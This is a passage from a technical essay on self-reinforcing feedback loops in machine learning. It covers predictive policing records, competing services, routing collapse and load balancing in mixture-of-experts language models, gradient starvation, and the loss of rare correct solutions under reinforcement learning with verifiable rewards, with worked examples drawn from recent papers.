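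Hardt offers a shortcut that needs no trial if the feedback is linear. In the video example, the first three values of θ are 0, 0.2 and 0.25. The second change is a quarter of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.25 and the stable value is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.2667, which the site can deploy directly. But the bank's feedback is a sudden jump, and its first three predictions might be 21%, 30% and 30%. The same calculation would then give a feedback strength of zero and miss the other stable model.

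*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by how much the operator must know about the distribution map. It notes that an operator can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but to check whether it is optimal, the operator must know how well every other model would perform on the data that other model would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved, so the incumbent's advantage matters most when feedback is strong.

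Standard statistics also understate the uncertainty in locating the stable model when each retraining uses a finite sample. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling errors carry over between rounds because each deployed model changes the data used to train the next. In a linear example with a feedback strength of 0.8, the variance after many rounds is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times the variance estimated from a single round's data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would then contain the stable value only about 76% of the time. Gao and colleagues correct for this by slightly perturbing the deployed model to estimate how the data respond. They tested their approach on simulated data, an education policy and a router that assigns questions to language models and learns from the responses that result. In all three settings, conventional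 intervals could miss the stable model much too often.

### Police patrols that follow their own records

Police patrols find crimes, and the records of those crimes influence where police patrol next. PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities have used, predicts crime from past incidents. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland and found that it repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with a model of one officer and two areas. Each day,

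chance of patrolling area A = recorded incidents in A ÷ recorded incidents in both areas

If the officer finds a crime, the area's record goes up by one. Nobody records crimes in the other area.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the records behave like a Pólya urn, and the patrols settle on a split that depends on the starting records and on luck. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%. A split proportional to those rates would send about 52% of patrols to B.

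This would take an extremely long time when the areas are so similar. On average, B's record grows in proportion to A's record raised to the power 1.1. If the two records started equal, A's would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B received nine patrols in ten. In practice, the starting records would matter much more than the small difference in crime.

Deleting old records speeds the process up. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, which started with 609 and 379. They estimated that the areas had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. They gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 days, the first area's share of patrols rose to about 100%. They report similar results without deletion, but the average growth rates in their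 model imply a share of only about 70% after 1,000 days. Deleting old data helped Hardt's language models because every generation received new real text, but in this simulation all the new data come from the patrols.

Residents' crime reports offer some protection, since they don't depend on patrols. If the police give reported and discovered incidents equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area a share of about 60%, close to 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

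Their own remedy is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the area. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, but the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police would keep only 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. In general, if A receives a share p of the patrols, the expected additions to the two records are

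p × (1 − p) × crime rate in A

(1 − p) × p × crime rate in B

The patrol shares cancel in the ratio, so the records come to reflect the crime rates. In simulations, the patrol shares appeared to converge to the right values. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input in this way, without changing the program, its allocation kept fluctuating around the right split.

The filter discards 82 of the 100 incidents in this example. The police could instead keep every incident and use importance weighting, as EXP3 does, but a single crime in a rarely visited area would then receive a large weight. Neither method can correct the record of an area that police never visit.

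### Services that compete for users

When services compete, users choose which one receives their data. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated predictors that use the same learning algorithm but start with different small samples. Users arrive one at a time, and each is e^a times as likely to choose a predictor that is right about them as one that is wrong, where a measures how well informed users are. Only the chosen predictor learns from the user.

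The predictors had similar accuracy on every group when users chose at random, but specialised when users were well informed. On a dataset of five hand postures, each of four neural networks became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. The networks' accuracy on the population as a whole fell, even though users received better predictions than if they had chosen at random.

Well-informed users also deprive a weak predictor of the data it needs to improve. If only one of two predictors is right about a group, the other receives 12% of that group at a = 2, but only about 0.03% at a = 8. Ginart and colleagues prove that if users always choose correctly, an unlucky starting sample can leave a predictor permanently inaccurate, even though the same algorithm on its own would eventually make no errors. Their bounds suggest that more starting data helps, and helps nearest-neighbour methods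 more than linear regression.

Adding competing predictors doesn't always help users. In one experiment, prediction quality peaked at 16 predictors. Users had too little choice when there were fewer, and each predictor had too little data when there were more.

In these simulations a small but accurate newcomer has no disadvantage, because users look only at current predictions. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, study markets in which existing share also matters. In their main example, each group of users divides its time among services, and a service's share of that time changes in proportion to

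old share × e^(−γ × the group's average loss with that service)

where γ sets how fast users respond. Apart from γ, this is Bayes' rule with losses in place of negative log probabilities. A service with a tiny share therefore grows exponentially within a group that it serves better than its rivals do. Meanwhile, each service adjusts its model to fit its current users.

Dean and colleagues prove that the total loss never rises, and that in a stable state each group normally uses a single service. But a stable state can still be bad. Suppose, in a case like theirs, that three groups making up 45%, 45% and 10% of users want settings of 0, 1 and 5 respectively, and that each group's loss is the squared distance from the setting it wants. With two services, there are at least two stable arrangements.

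| Arrangement | First service | Second service | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.5, for the groups at 0 and 1 | 5, for the group at 5 | 0.23 |
| Worse | 0, for the group at 0 | 1.73, for the groups at 1 and 5 | 1.31 |

Suppose the market is in the worse arrangement and a third service enters with a setting of 5 and a millionth of each group's time. If γ = 0.1 and the new service keeps its setting, then after about 13 rounds the group at 5 spends as much time with it as with the second service. The second service can then move to 1, and every group gets what it wants.

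If the newcomer retrains immediately, it ends up serving a different group. Its first few users come from all three groups, so its setting falls from 5 to their average, 0.95. The group at 5 leaves, but the group at 1 gradually switches to the newcomer, and after roughly 260 rounds its members are as likely as not to choose it. As that group leaves the second service, the second service's setting moves to 5. The newcomer survives whether or not it retrains immediately, but if it does, it loses the accuracy it had when it entered.

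Dean and colleagues also prove that if a service splits into two identical halves, the market becomes unstable unless all of the service's groups already have their ideal setting. In the unstable case, a small difference between the halves leads to a lower total loss. In simulations with 50 groups, adding services reduced the total loss, though some groups ended up worse off.

These results are probably too favourable to newcomers, because every service in them learns the exact average preferences of its users, however few it has. With a sample of a dozen users, a newcomer's first retraining might put its setting almost anywhere between 0 and 2. Dean and colleagues leave open how sample size affects a new service's ability to enter a market.

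Loyal users keep a service from disappearing but can make its model worse. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each user goes to a habitual favourite with probability τ and otherwise to whichever service has the lowest loss for them. For any τ of at least one half, Narang and colleagues construct a market in which one service ends up with an arbitrarily high loss over the whole population, even though a model exists that would serve everyone well. This market has only one equilibrium, so the same thing happens even if the service starts with that better model. Retraining on its loyal users' data replaces the general model with a specialised one. If τ is below one half, there may be several equilibria, and the starting models can determine which one the market reaches.

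Narang and colleagues propose that a service query its competitors' models for predictions about people outside its own user base, and train partly on those predictions. In a test that predicted employment from census data, this raised one service's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everybody. In a separate test, 50 queries produced most of the improvement. None of the competitors had to be accurate overall, because the service sent each query about a person to the competitor that similar people preferred. A service that doesn't know these preferences needs either one competitor it knows to be accurate overall or a group in which most competitors are accurate overall.

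## Experts and subnetworks inside a neural network

In many neural networks, a small component called a *router* determines which other parts of the network receive data, much as users determine which of several competing services receives theirs. Networks with these routers contain *mixture-of-experts layers*, and they include most of the leading open language models of 2026, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026).

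A mixture-of-experts layer consists of the router and many separate subnetworks, the *experts*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, and the layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, typically with softmax weights:

weight of expert i = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the selected experts

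The network can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four such models. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer and 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token.

During training, the router's choices affect which experts learn from the text, but not the text that the network has to predict, so this is selective feedback. If the router doesn't select an expert for a token, that expert doesn't run on it and gets no training from it. Yoon and colleagues show that the prediction error changes the router's score for a selected expert according to how that expert's output compares with the layer's combined output, but doesn't change the other experts' scores.

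An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on improves faster, which raises its scores and brings it more tokens. This can continue until a few experts receive nearly all the tokens, which is called *routing collapse*.

### Why undoing the cause may not undo the collapse

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this process to two experts with one score each. At each step, the router picks an expert at random with softmax probabilities. A parameter T, the *temperature*, makes the choice more even when it is high. The picked expert's score rises in proportion to a, the strength of reinforcement, and both scores decay towards zero at a rate γ, which Kiselev calls forgetting. Averaged over many small steps, the difference y between the scores follows

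rate of change of y = a × tanh(y ÷ 2T) − γ × y + h

Here tanh(y ÷ 2T) is the difference between the two experts' shares of the tokens, and h is any constant advantage the data or the design gives one expert.

Suppose first that h is zero. Near y = 0, tanh(y ÷ 2T) is about y ÷ 2T, so a small difference grows at a rate of a ÷ 2T − γ. An even split is therefore stable only up to a threshold:

a = 2γT

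Above this threshold, any small difference grows until one expert dominates. With γ = T = 1 and a = 4, that expert ends up with 98% of the tokens.

Now suppose that the design gradually gives the starved expert an advantage and then gradually takes it away again.

| Advantage of the starved expert (h) | Its share as h rises | Its share as h falls again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 98.8% |
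| 1.0 | 9.9% | 99.3% |
| 1.07 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The starved expert's share stays low until its advantage h passes about 1.066, then jumps to 99%. Removing this advantage does not reverse the jump, because the expert now receives enough tokens to sustain its own score. A quirk in the early data can likewise put one expert ahead permanently, because removing the quirk only returns h to zero, where both lopsided states are stable. To restore an even split, the designer must make a less than 2γT, for example by weakening the reinforcement or raising the temperature.

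Kiselev finds that with N experts, the even split loses stability at a = NγT. Larger layers therefore have a higher threshold, but the same equations allow collapse well below it. With 128 experts, γ = T = 1 and a = 10, the even split and a state in which one expert receives 99.4% of the tokens are both stable.

Reinforcement in this model doesn't depend on how well the selected expert performed, so accuracy can affect the outcome only through h. An expert whose better predictions were worth an advantage of 1.0 would stay at about 10% if it started behind. Kiselev also trained small networks to test the model's general conclusions. In one that classified handwritten digits with two experts of only four hidden units each, a built-in bias towards one expert concentrated the load and reduced accuracy. Kiselev notes that if the experts are wide enough, one can do the whole task and collapse hardly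 matters.

### How long a suppressed expert takes to recover

Kiselev's model describes which states are stable. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ask how long recovery takes once the training signal favours a suppressed expert. Let p be the expert's probability when it has one rival, and let A be its advantage, meaning how quickly the loss would fall as probability moved from the rival to this expert. They compare three ways of updating p:

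Bayes-like update: rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × A

gradient descent on softmax scores: rate of change of p = 2 × p² × (1 − p)² × A

direct projection: rate of change of p = ½ × A

Direct projection adjusts the probabilities themselves and keeps their sum at one, so a small p changes as fast as a large one. Under the Bayes-like update, the log odds rise at a constant rate, as they do on average in a Bayesian mixture when a component has a fixed advantage.

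Gradient descent on the scores is slower because a small p weakens the signal twice. A slight change in the score changes p by only p × (1 − p) times as much. Because the loss depends on the score only through p, this factor shrinks the gradient, so the score barely moves. The same factor then shrinks the effect of that movement on p. (The 2 is there because the rival's score falls as the expert's rises.) If A is always one, reaching even odds takes the following times.

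| Starting probability | Bayes-like update | Gradient descent on softmax scores | Direct projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 5,009 | 1.0 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 500,000 | 1.0 |

Raising the probability p from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes half of the 5,009 time units. While p is small, 1/p falls by about two per time unit. The log barrier that CORRAL uses similarly lowers 1/p in small, equal steps. The slowness also protects losing experts. If the advantage were reversed, an expert at even odds would take another 5,009 time units to fall to 0.0001.

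With more than two experts, a suppressed expert's probability also depends on how its rivals' scores change. Suppose two rivals have 90% and 10% of the probability and the larger one is better. As the smaller rival falls from 10% to 1%, an expert that started at 0.0001 drops to about 0.00003, even if it is better than both of them. Its own score hardly moves, because its probability is so small, while the leading rival's score rises. Under the Bayes-like update, its probability would have risen throughout, because that update raises the probability of any expert that beats the average. If the larger rival is instead the worse of the two, its score falls and the suppressed expert's probability can grow exponentially. At first, this can happen even if that expert is no better than average.

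The experts' abilities have been fixed so far, but Xu and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which the experts learn. All experts have the same target, each can adjust its output freely, and each learns in proportion to its probability. They prove that every expert ends with a positive probability from any finite starting point. This is because the combined output approaches the target exponentially fast. The router's training signal shrinks with the error, so the scores can move only a finite distance in total.

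An expert that survives in this way may still have very little weight. Its guaranteed minimum weight is smaller when the experts learn more slowly relative to the router. The final weights don't measure accuracy, because training stops as soon as the experts' combined output is right. Both the theorem and the recovery times assume that every expert runs on every input, which isn't true of a layer that runs only the few experts the router ranks highest.

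### Recovery in a small language model

Xu and colleagues then tested recovery in a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The model had six layers, 50 to 55 million parameters, and eight experts per layer, two of which were selected for each token. They trained it to predict the next token in news articles, without any mechanism for balancing the load across experts.

After 29,950 steps, they chose one expert in each of the four middle layers, suppressed it for 1,024 steps, and set its average probability to 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04. From each starting point they ran two copies for another 1,024 steps on identical data. One copy trained normally. In the other, they replaced the router's gradients for the suppressed expert and its strongest rival with the average of the two, but only on the class of articles where the suppressed expert had its highest probability. The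 router could then no longer learn from those articles which of the two experts to favour. An expert counted as recovered when its average probability was at least 0.05 at two checks in a row, 64 steps apart.

| Starting probability | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, altered training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.02 | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 0.04 | 85.9% | 81.3% |

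Over 16 pairs of random seeds, the alteration raised the average recovery time from 796 to 840 steps, counting unrecovered experts as 1,024 steps. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 31 to 58 steps. When a limit on the number of tokens each expert could accept discarded about 35% of the assignments, the alteration raised the average from 811 to 870 steps over eight pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 81 steps for the increase.

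The signal about which expert suits which articles therefore helps recovery, but removing it for one class delays recovery by only 6% or 7%. The experiment doesn't test the 5,009-unit calculation. The network used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which probably cancels much of the first shrinking factor. The suppressed experts had also each held at least 5% of the probability before suppression, so they had already learned something useful, unlike an expert that collapse starves from the beginning.

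### Noise, balancing losses and biases

Designers have mostly tried to prevent collapse instead of waiting for recovery. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the router's scores, so that lower-scoring experts sometimes received tokens, and penalised uneven use. Google's GShard and Switch Transformer, published in 2020 and 2021, also used penalties of this kind. The Switch version is

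balance loss = λ × N × sum over experts of (share of tokens received × average router probability)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With eight experts, it equals λ when use is even and approaches 8λ when one expert receives everything.

*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) notes that the penalty's gradients can conflict with those of the prediction error, which can slow training or limit the network's final quality. *EMO* (2026) trains a model to use a consistent group of experts within each document. Computing a balance loss over only a few documents at a time works against this, because it pushes each document to use every expert. Computing the loss over many documents largely removed the conflict, since different documents can use different experts.

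Many recent models use *expert-wise biases* instead, sometimes with a small balance loss as well. The layer adds a bias to each expert's score when it selects experts, but leaves the bias out when it weights their outputs. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the rule in DeepSeek-V3, an open language model from China. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded expert by the same amount. This rule adds no term to the loss, so it does not directly interfere with the prediction gradients.

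Each expert's bias is commonly adjusted by 0.001 per training step. The difference between two experts' biases can therefore change by at most 0.002 per step, so cancelling a score difference of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps. Hernanz observed such delays in models with 55 and 108 million active parameters. With Muon, an optimiser that many open models now use, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received four to seven times its fair share early in training. This happened because all the router's inputs shared a component that raised the same experts' scores for every token. Subtracting the average input removed the overload and changed the loss by less than 0.003 over 3,000 steps, so the overload had almost no effect on these small models' accuracy. In a large model, where experts are often on separate machines, it would slow training or force the system to drop tokens.

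With a fixed step, the biases also never settle, because each one moves by the full amount even when the load is almost balanced. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, suspected that this contributed to instability in early runs of their 400-billion-parameter model. They made the step depend on the size of the imbalance, so an expert with 10% too many tokens gets about a fifth of the maximum step, and they smoothed the steps over time. The final run had no sudden jumps in loss, but Hernanz points out that the team made six changes at once without testing them separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the step fixed early in training and then gradually shrinking it to zero. Kimi K3, another open model, calculates its biases directly from the previous batch's scores.

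Hernanz cites a proof by Han and Zhong that, under the basic rule, the biases bring each expert's token count to within N − 1 of its fair share if the router's scores stay fixed and the step is small enough. But in real training the scores change along with the experts, and balancing still sometimes fails. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses both biases and a balance loss, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times later. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1, the experts in the first three mixture-of-experts layers collapsed one layer after another until training broke down.

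Balancing can revive experts as well as protect them. In an image classifier described in *E = T*H/(O+B)* (2026), 12 experts were inactive after ten passes through the data, but only four after 80. Of five mechanisms, only the balance loss was necessary for the revival. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that 30–32% of experts died under earlier settings. In most of the later runs, each token used one expert at first and then several, and at most 6% of experts died.

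### In use, but not necessarily accurate

These remedies don't take into account how well an expert predicts. The balance loss and the biases depend only on how many tokens each expert receives and on the router's scores, so they would send tokens to a useless expert as readily as to an excellent one. Hernanz cites an audit of released models in which the biases often overrode the router's scores. In some layers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, most tokens did not go to their highest-scoring expert. This almost never happened in DeepSeek-V3.

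Early in training, this indifference does little harm, because all the experts start with random weights and whichever ones receive tokens will learn. The bank's conditionally accurate model was accurate from the start and only lacked influence, but an expert that receives few tokens is usually just untrained, like the website's recommendation program that never finished experimenting. An expert can even get worse when it receives few tokens. Hernanz discusses a model with about 60 billion parameters in which many experts in the lowest layers received so little gradient that *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all weights, made them nearly irrelevant. Removing them barely changed the model's output.

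Forcing even use of the experts should do more harm later in training, when they have different skills. In *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, Mouzouni (2026) estimates how strongly a model's routing favours even loads over the experts with the highest scores. In OLMoE-1B-7B, this measure rose from about 14 to between 36 and 39 early in training, then fell to 8.5 by the end. Mouzouni interprets this to mean that the router first spreads the load and later trades balance for quality. But Mouzouni estimates quality from the router's own scores, so the estimates cannot reveal an expert that is better than its scores indicate.

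Yoon and colleagues looked for such experts directly. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, for each token, compared the router's selection in one layer with 32 alternatives of the same size. For each selection, they recorded the probability the model gave to the actual next token. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternatives.

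| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's selection was the best of 33 | Probability with router's selection | Probability with best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On difficult tokens, the router chose the best selection of experts no more often than the roughly 3% expected by chance, although better selections were available for the same amount of compute. The gap of 20 percentage points exaggerates the problem, because the best of 33 selections, picked with knowledge of the answer, will look good even if the differences are mostly luck. But Yoon and colleagues also retrained the last layer's router alone, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favour selections that had worked better. This slightly raised the model's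 success rate on competition mathematics, so at least some of the misrouting was real and correctable.

These overlooked experts are the closest match to an accurate component with little influence. They have useful skills, presumably because balancing kept them in training, but ordinary training never compares them with the selected experts on the tokens where they would help. Balancing may send them more tokens overall, but it doesn't identify those tokens. Yoon and colleagues suggest running a few alternative selections during training and comparing the errors, but it isn't clear whether this would take too much compute at full scale.

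### Useful features that a network learns late or never

Ordinary networks have no router, but the features they detect, such as colours and shapes, still compete for training signal. A classifier usually trains on log loss, and each example's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, little gradient remains for learning the others. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2021).

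Suppose two features each predict a yes-or-no label perfectly, but the first produces a signal ten times as strong. A single-layer classifier starts with zero weight on both. Each weight grows in proportion to the strength of its feature's signal, and the feature's contribution to the output is its weight times that strength, so the weaker feature always contributes 1% as much as the stronger one. The classifier reaches 99% confidence after about 102 time units. With only the weaker feature, it would take about 10,300 units. With both present, the weaker feature's contribution after 10,300 units would by itself give only 52% confidence.

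Adding a layer makes the difference far larger. The strength of each feature's path is the product of two weights, and each weight grows in proportion to the other, so a path that is already strong grows faster. If both paths start at 0.0001, then by the time the network is 99% confident, the stronger feature contributes over 150,000 times as much as the weaker one. The weaker feature is just as accurate, but its path has grown only threefold, and there is almost no error left to train it.

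Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from growing ever more confident from one feature alone. The penalty improved accuracy in tests where an easy feature, such as the colour of a digit, no longer predicted the label.

Later work found that networks often learn the neglected features but make little use of them. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2022) studied networks trained on bird pictures, about 95% of which had a background that matched the type of bird (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land). The networks relied heavily on the background. But retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures where background and type were unrelated, made them about as reliable on mismatched pictures as specialised training methods did, so the earlier layers had evidently learned to recognise the birds too. The background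 gives the wrong answer in the 5% of training pictures that are mismatched, whereas the stronger feature in the two-feature example is never wrong. Those errors probably helped the networks learn to recognise the birds, because other features could correct them.

A useful solution can also take over long after the training error has almost disappeared. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. The networks soon memorised the entries they saw, but in some cases they needed many times more training steps to learn to fill in the missing ones, an effect known as *grokking*. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed one such network and found that a general method for calculating the entries had been developing gradually while accuracy on the missing ones was still poor.

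Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) explain the delay as a competition between two subnetworks, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the answers by a general method. Memorising is quicker to learn, but it needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general method needs about the same weights for any number. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts influence to the general method, even though both fit the training data. This implies that the general method should lose its advantage when there are few enough examples. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the general method and trained them further on a much smaller set of examples, and the networks went back to memorising.

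## Rare correct solutions in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces its own training data, whereas the networks in the last examples learned from data that people had prepared. The usual method for mathematics and programming is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong by comparing the final result with a known solution or by running the code on tests. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the updated model then writes the next set.

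The components here are different ways of solving the same problem, and a component's weight is the probability that the model's answer uses it. For example, to make 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9, a model can write 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The checker marks both as right, no matter which one the model writes more often. A rare correct solution resembles the bank's conditionally accurate model in this respect. But the feedback is selective, because the model learns only from the answers it writes.

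### Why the commoner solution gains

GRPO, the most widely used training method of this kind, has the model write a group of perhaps 8 or 16 answers to each problem. A right answer gets a mark of one and a wrong answer zero, and each answer then receives

advantage = (its mark − the group's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the group's marks

Training changes the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. All the right answers in a group have the same advantage, so a new solution is reinforced no more than another copy of a familiar one. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

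A solution with probability p appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, the solution appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, and the other 85% do not directly reinforce it.

Larger groups would not remove the problem, because the average update also favours the commoner solution. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a simple model in which every possible answer has its own softmax score. If P is the total probability of a right answer, gradient ascent on P gives

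rate of change of an answer's score = p × (mark − P)

The factor p appears because the model trains more often on answers that it writes more often. For two correct solutions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it follows that

rate of change of ln(p₁ ÷ p₂) = (1 − P) × (p₁ − p₂)

The ratio shifts toward the more common solution as long as the model still makes mistakes. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives a drift of the same form for GRPO. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) proves that two newer methods, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, follow the same average path at different speeds.

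A solution can lose ground to a rival and still become more probable. To see when it shrinks outright, suppose that one common correct solution has probability c, a single wrong answer has nearly all the rest, and a second correct solution is very rare. The rare solution's own score hardly moves, just as the score of a nearly unused expert hardly moves in a softmax router. The common solution's score rises at a rate of c × (1 − c), which takes probability from the rare one. The wrong answer's score falls at the same rate, which gives some back. Whichever of the two is more probable has the larger effect, so

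rate of change of ln(rare solution's probability) ≈ −c × (1 − c) × (2c − 1)

The rare solution grows while c is below one half and shrinks once c is above it. Real models can make many different mistakes, which lowers this threshold. With nine equally likely wrong answers instead of one, it falls to one tenth.

This depends on the update rule. The *natural gradient* measures the size of a training step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. In this model it removes the factor p, so each score changes at a rate of mark − P. The scores of two correct solutions then rise equally fast, and the ratio of their probabilities stays constant, as it would under the Bayes-like update that Xu and colleagues studied. The table shows a common solution that starts at 20% and a rare one that starts at 1%, with a single wrong answer.

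| Share of right answers | Rare solution, ordinary gradient | Rare solution, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.27% | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.09% | 4.8% |

By the time the ordinary gradient has made the model right 99% of the time, the common solution is about 370 times as likely as the rare one, up from 20 times. The rare solution then appears in 4% of groups of 16. The natural gradient avoids this collapse when the rewards are equal, which contradicts the claim by Sinha and colleagues that the collapse is independent of the optimisation algorithm. Lochab and colleagues point out that once every answer is right, any division of probability among the correct solutions earns the same reward.

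Chance adds to the imbalance. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a model with 300 possible answers, including two families of correct ones. Even when the two families started equally probable, one pulled ahead, generally by more when the groups of sampled answers were smaller. Across runs with equal and unequal starts, one family fell below an average of one appearance per group within 1,000 steps in 832 of 900 runs. Only 2.6% of those families rose back above that level in the next 200 updates.

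In a real language model, different solutions share most of the same parameters, so training on one can also make another more probable. The equations show the direction in which training tends to change the solutions' probabilities, but measuring the actual loss of rare correct solutions requires experiments.

### One attempt and many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the model still solves A almost every time, but its chance of solving B drops from 99% to 23%, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

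*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

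Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the original model's. In both cases, the original model still did better at large k. A penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, training on answers written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every k.

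Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. On two contest problems they examined closely, the trained model gave answers that the original model was already likely to write.

Pass@k is an indirect test of whether rare solutions survive. It measures the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it falls only when the model stops finding any correct solution to some problems within those attempts. A model could lose nine of its ten ways of solving every problem without any change in pass@k.

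A fall in pass@k also doesn't mean that the model can no longer solve a problem. In the example, problem B still has a success rate of 0.1%, so about 700 attempts would give an even chance of solving it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) defines collapse as a loss of probability because a softmax model generally gives some probability to every answer it can write. But if each attempt costs money, a solution that takes 700 attempts to find may be too expensive to be of practical use.

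### Training on problems the model has already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, and that is its true success rate, the probability that 256 attempts would all fail is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on this problem can add almost nothing to pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the most common solution. Chen and colleagues call this *overtraining*. Even allowing for the possibility that one success in eight was luck, they estimate that a small improvement raises pass@256 about 32 times as much on a problem with no successes as on a problem with one.

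They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16% of the training at first and 64% by the end. Over the last 15 passes, the average share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

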